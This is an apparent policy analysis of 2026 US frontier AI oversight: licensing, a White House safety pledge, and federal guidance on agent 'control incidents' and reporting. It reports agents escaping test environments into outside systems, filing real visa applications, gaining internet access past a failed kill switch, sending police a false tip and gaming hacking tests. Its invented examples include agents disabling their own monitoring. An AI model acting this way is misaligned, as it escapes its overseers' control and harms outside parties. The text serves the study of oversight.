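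In the 30 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic does not keep its commitments. Anthropic has promised to give the government access to frontier models before release, and the letter covers cooperation on future releases. For Anthropic, access that the order describes as voluntary may therefore have become a condition of staying on the market. The full terms are not public, so it is hard to be sure.

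The right of appeal is the weakest part of the system. Anthropic got access to its models restored through private talks. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives wrote to Commerce to ask who in the administration decides whether to restore access, what criteria apply to a license, whether the department would write a general rule with public comment, and whether other developers had received similar orders (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A formal licensing law would normally settle most of these questions in advance.

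Customers had even less say. A retailer whose refund agent ran on Fable 5 would have had to find another model that Friday evening, with no chance to object. Spencer Fane now advises companies to write contracts that cover losing a model through government action, and to require suppliers to show that they can switch models.

There is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic was, in practice, subject to licensing in June, since it needed permission and faced penalties without it. The evidence for OpenAI is only suggestive. Two cases within a month do not establish that all frontier developers now need approval, and the framework that might show whether they do is secret.

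### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Some of the secrecy is easy to justify because, as with other hidden benchmarks, it keeps the NSA's tasks out of training data. Publishing the tasks might also reveal unrepaired software flaws or methods the NSA itself uses. Companies need protection too, because testers may learn about a model's design, training data and weaknesses. The order calls for confidentiality and limits on how officials use what they receive, but the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting such material in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

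Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government applies its standard evenly. Suppose two companies' models each complete 60% of the classified tasks, but officials ask only one company to delay its release. If the scores and the threshold are secret, outsiders can't notice the unequal treatment. The companies might not notice either, because the order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate" but gives developers no right to see them.

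Mistakes in classified tests are also harder to find, because far fewer people can read the logs. CAISI learned of the difference in its SWE-bench Verified setup from published logs. In the Fable case, the public dispute became possible only after details of the jailbreak came out, which let Anthropic run the same task on other models and let outside specialists judge how serious the flaw was.

The reasons for hiding test questions do not apply to most of the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the voluntary framework to be secret. The administration could publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision, how it chooses trusted partners and how a developer can object, without revealing any test questions. It could also let experts outside the NSA who have security clearances repeat a sample of the tests and report whether they got the same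 results. CAISI is an obvious candidate, since its agreements with developers already allow work in classified facilities.

Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot establish its scope. Conner's October article lists open questions, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety testing because nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework had anything to do with UK AISI's lack of early access to Mythos 5.1.

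## The September 2026 company pledge and the October guidance on agent incidents

The June order dealt with how well a model can hack. By the end of the summer, agents doing things nobody had told them to do had become a more urgent problem. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that agents had left their test environments and that some had reached other organizations' systems, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The legal research institute LawAI (2026) reports that UK AISI also announced a serious failure. Many of the companies' researchers think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, which would mean the public knows about only a small share of them.

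Some of the cases did not involve hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which Anthropic had a model practice on a copy of a US government form, but the model used the real State Department website instead. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

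### What the six companies signed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted the heads of large AI companies at the White House and published the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the document "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

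Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers in the pledge: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The companies agree to have controls that keep their technology behaving as intended, and to fix problems promptly. Outside auditors then check that the controls and monitoring work, and that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the pledge text quoted in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

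The fourth layer is less clear. President Trump said a board would oversee the safety of AI tools but did not say who would sit on it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes "board-level scrutiny", which would normally mean scrutiny by each company's own directors. Directors owe their duties to the company, so they would be a much weaker check than an outside board.

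### What "morally binding" leaves open

The President called the pledge "morally binding". TechSpot notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, and the pledge includes no consequence for breaking it.

If an auditor stages 50 forbidden actions in a test and a developer's monitoring misses ten, the developer could publish the result and repair the monitoring. It could also keep the report private, dispute the method and hire a different auditor the next year. Both courses seem compatible with the pledge, as long as the company eventually fixes the problem.

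Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances. But securities law requires listed American companies to have those audits and publish the results, and the accountants must follow set standards. AI auditors have no comparable standards yet, so two audits of the same system could cover entirely different things.

Critics already complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known auditors, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established cybersecurity firms. The complaint is partly right, because CAISI's 2025 attack on ChatGPT Agent took expertise in both cybersecurity and model behavior. But a conventional security firm, which knows how to investigate a break-in, may know little about how models behave. The pledge would allow a developer to hire one firm of each kind.

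Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the pledge in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Six chief rivals have now publicly accepted outside audits, so it would be awkward for any of them to refuse one later. The pledge could also become legally binding. The White House was considering this in September, according to Open Magazine. California law would require a developer to keep the promise if the developer included it in the safety framework that the state requires it to publish.

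The government's tone hardened within two weeks. In early October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. One day later, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on the same subject.

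### Control incidents and near-misses

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Companies that deploy such agents may also be able to use it.

Under the guidance, a control incident occurs when an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" breach explicit or implicit limits that its operator set to define the task or to keep people in charge. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

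"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an attacker hijacks an agent with a hidden instruction or builds a backdoor into the model, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. Ordinary cybersecurity guidance already covers those cases, in which the AI system is usually the target. In a control incident, the system is the source of the problem. A control incident can also be a cybersecurity incident, for example if an uninstructed agent breaks into another company's network, but some control incidents, such as an agent making an unauthorized payment, are not.

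Three invented events show where the lines fall.

| Event | Who directed the action | Did the limit hold? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer tests a bookkeeping agent on made-up accounts, and the agent emails a real supplier to demand a missing invoice | Nobody | No | Control incident, if the action is "significant" |
| The online retailer's refund agent reads hidden text in a receipt and pays a fraudster $5,000 | The fraudster | No | Cybersecurity incident |
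| An agent in a test tries to open an account with a real bank, and a network block stops it | Nobody | Yes | Near-miss |

The distinction between the first two events is useful because they need different fixes. The retailer has to stop its agent from treating text from strangers as instructions. No stranger was involved in the bookkeeping incident, so the developer has to examine the agent's behavior and the test environment.

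Several of the words still require judgment. One polite email to a supplier may not be "significant", but 500 probably would be. "Implicit" could be read broadly, since the models that looked up answers to CAISI's hacking puzzles broke no stated rule but arguably broke an unstated one. Mixed cases are even harder to classify. If the fraudster's text asked only for a refund and the agent then deleted the payment record on its own, the deletion could be a control incident within a cybersecurity incident.

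This definition applies regardless of what the agent believes. An event would still meet it if the agent wrongly reasoned that its targets were simulated, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 often did in UK AISI's test.

The agencies have not been fully consistent in defining control incidents. In its own announcement, NSA (2026) described them as "significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". That wording might not cover an agent that switched off its own monitoring in a sealed test, though the guidance clearly does. Companies should use the guidance's definition, because it lets them learn from test failures that do no harm.

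### The five stages

The guidance contains ten practices, in the order in which a company would need them.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organization and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analyzing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down the activity |
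| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying the government; 10. Sharing information publicly |

The technical controls amount to giving an agent only the access its task needs, restricting its connections to other systems and agents, testing those restrictions in advance, and having a fast way to stop the agent. Organizational preparation includes drills, a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and partnerships with independent auditors.

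Detection was a weak point in the summer's incidents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because people cannot read that much data. According to Johnson, the guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone. A sensible approach would be to have AI systems screen everything and people read the flagged cases, plus a random sample of the rest to find what the monitors miss.

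### Scoring severity

The guidance recommends that each organization set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses before any occur. Severity can depend on what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company. Some other practices in the guidance may apply only to more serious incidents. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now companies write their own scales.

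Two reasonable scales can lead to opposite decisions about the same incident. Suppose Company A and Company B each rate the agent's action and its impact from 1 to 5. Company A multiplies the ratings and notifies the government if the result is 12 or above. Company B uses the higher rating and notifies the government if it is 4 or above.

| Invented event | Action | Impact | Company A | Company B |
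|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent switches off its monitoring in a sealed test | 5 | 1 | 5, no notice | 5, notice |
| Agent sends ten unwanted emails to strangers | 3 | 2 | 6, no notice | 3, no notice |
| Agent deletes another company's files | 4 | 5 | 20, notice | 5, notice |

Company A's formula can never flag an event with the lowest impact rating, because such an event can score at most 5 × 1. Nearly every near-miss would get that rating. Until the agencies publish a common scale, different developers' counts of "serious incidents" will be hard to compare.

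Near-misses deserve better treatment than that because they help measure whether a control works. Suppose an agent tries 150 times to get past a network block and never succeeds. If the attempts are independent and the company would detect any success, the calculation used earlier for 100 test scenarios rules out a failure rate above about 2%, at 95% confidence. A company with only five attempts, all blocked, can rule out only failure rates above 45%. Both companies can truthfully report zero incidents, so readers need the number of near-misses to know which has the better evidence. The count loses its value if it includes thousands of routine blocked connections, so the criteria have to exclude them.

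### Evidence

After an incident, the company has to reconstruct what the agent did. Hoefer lists tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report among the steps the guidance calls for. Ordinary logs are not enough because an agent with wide access, or an employee who made a mistake, might change or delete them.

The order of the steps also matters. The guidance recommends running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning computing environments that the company discards after a task. This limits what an agent can leave behind, but discarding the environment destroys evidence unless the company copies the logs elsewhere while the agent is still running. Shutting an agent down in a hurry can also destroy evidence.

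Good evidence also keeps developers from classifying incidents in their own favor. A developer would generally rather say that an attacker hijacked its agent than that the agent acted alone, because the first explanation makes the company a victim. Only a record of what the agent read before it acted can show which explanation is correct.

### OpenAI's pause

Under the guidance, a company should verify and strengthen its containment before resuming a project. Senior executives, once they know the risks, should also take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project.

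OpenAI had recently done much of this on its own. According to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. TechSpot reported in a headline at the time that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

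The pause is good evidence that a company will sometimes put itself at a real disadvantage without a legal duty to do so. For 11 days, OpenAI held back its most valuable work while its competitors were free to continue. The work was still paused when OpenAI signed the Joint Commitment, and it restarted about two weeks before the guidance came out, so neither document can explain the decision to pause. This was also OpenAI's second pause in just over a month. In August the company had announced that it would stop some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*.

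But OpenAI decided when the danger was serious enough to stop, what counted as a repair and when to start again. It also wrote the public account. Another developer with the same evidence could have kept training, and the pledge would have given nobody the power to object.

A 35-second shutdown also prevents little harm if detecting the problem takes two months. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October.

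### Telling the people affected, the government and the public

The guidance treats these as three separate practices with different purposes. The Philadelphia police needed to know quickly so that officers would not waste time on an invented crime. The guidance also gives developers channels for telling NIST, the NSA and CISA about incidents and near-misses, and the agencies can compare reports from several companies to look for recurring failures. Publication lets outside researchers, customers and smaller developers learn from the case.

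A company can do one of these without the others. If it notifies only the government, the public may never hear of the incident, especially since CAISI has not published a detailed report on an unreleased American model since 2024. A published account doesn't have to include the technical steps. In its October disclosures, Anthropic described what its models had done, when, and who was affected, which is enough detail for most purposes.

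Hoefer points out, however, that a useful report may describe what failed, which safeguards fell short and what the engineers knew at the time. A plaintiff's lawyer or a prosecutor would want the same information. A company's own lawyers will therefore tend to make its reports shorter and vaguer, even if the engineers would like to share everything.

### The May 2026 workshop

NIST had begun work on AI incidents before the summer. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) explains that the AI Action Plan called for NIST to lead efforts to include AI in existing incident response plans. NIST held a workshop on 14 May and published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621.

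The participants discussed current practice, gaps in preparation and who should do what. NIST used their comments to draw up a list of future work, which includes improving how organizations share information about incidents and updating SP 800-61, its general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents, last revised in 2025. The workshop slides in Nelson (2026), *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describe AI as the target of an attack, or as a means of deception for an attacker or a defender. The October guidance addresses a case that fits neither role, in which an agent causes an incident with no attacker involved.

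The refund agent shows why the participants were concerned about responsibilities. If it starts paying customers who never asked for a refund, the retailer has the order records, but the company that made the model may have the only detailed record of how the agent reached its decisions, so neither can find the cause alone. A contract could require each company to share its records with the other within a day, but they would have to agree to that before anything went wrong.

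Another set of slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society so that everyone can learn. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body of an event that meets set criteria. Much of the argument over mandatory reporting depends on which one a speaker means.

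### Should reporting be mandatory?

At an August 2026 event on the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient." Arnold called for mandatory reporting, a power to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into how companies use AI internally, and a clear government plan for responding. The pledge and the guidance came later, but neither provides any of the legal powers Arnold asked for.

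The incentives support Arnold. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $2 million in legal fees and lost business, while hiding it costs $10 million if it is discovered. Financially, the company gains by hiding any incident with less than a 20% chance of discovery. That chance could be high for a break-in, which an outside victim may well notice, but nobody outside the company would notice a near-miss in a sealed test. Voluntary reporting is therefore likely to be weakest for the events that outsiders have no other way to learn about.

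The main argument for voluntary sharing is trust. Companies tell more to people who cannot punish them, and an engineer who expects a lawsuit will write less down. In its own analysis of Germany's planned AI security institute, LawAI warns that developers may withhold confidential information if the institute is too close to regulators who could use it against them. Voluntary practices are also easier to revise, which helps while nobody has settled what "significant" means or how to score severity. A definition that Congress writes in 2027 could easily fit the agents of 2028 badly.

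The public knows about these incidents largely because companies and UK AISI disclosed them, which defenders of the voluntary approach can also cite in its favor. But those disclosures don't show how many other incidents companies kept to themselves, and the summer's best-known cases had outside victims who might have spoken up anyway.

A legal deadline for reporting incidents would fix less than its supporters might hope. In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a rule that gave companies 72 hours from discovery would have shortened only the last part, perhaps by a week or so. To shorten the rest, a law would have to require adequate monitoring and have someone inspect it. The power to investigate that Arnold requested is therefore more important than the duty to report, because without it a company that never looks for incidents has nothing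 to report and breaks no rule.

American aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must notify federal investigators of accidents immediately. Pilots can confidentially report their own close calls to a NASA-run program, and the aviation regulator generally does not use those reports to punish them. For AI, Congress could require developers to report control incidents that reach an outside party, which are fairly easy to define, and protect voluntary reports of near-misses from use in lawsuits. The protection should cover only the report, so a company would still be responsible for any harm it caused, and a court could still order it to produce the underlying logs.
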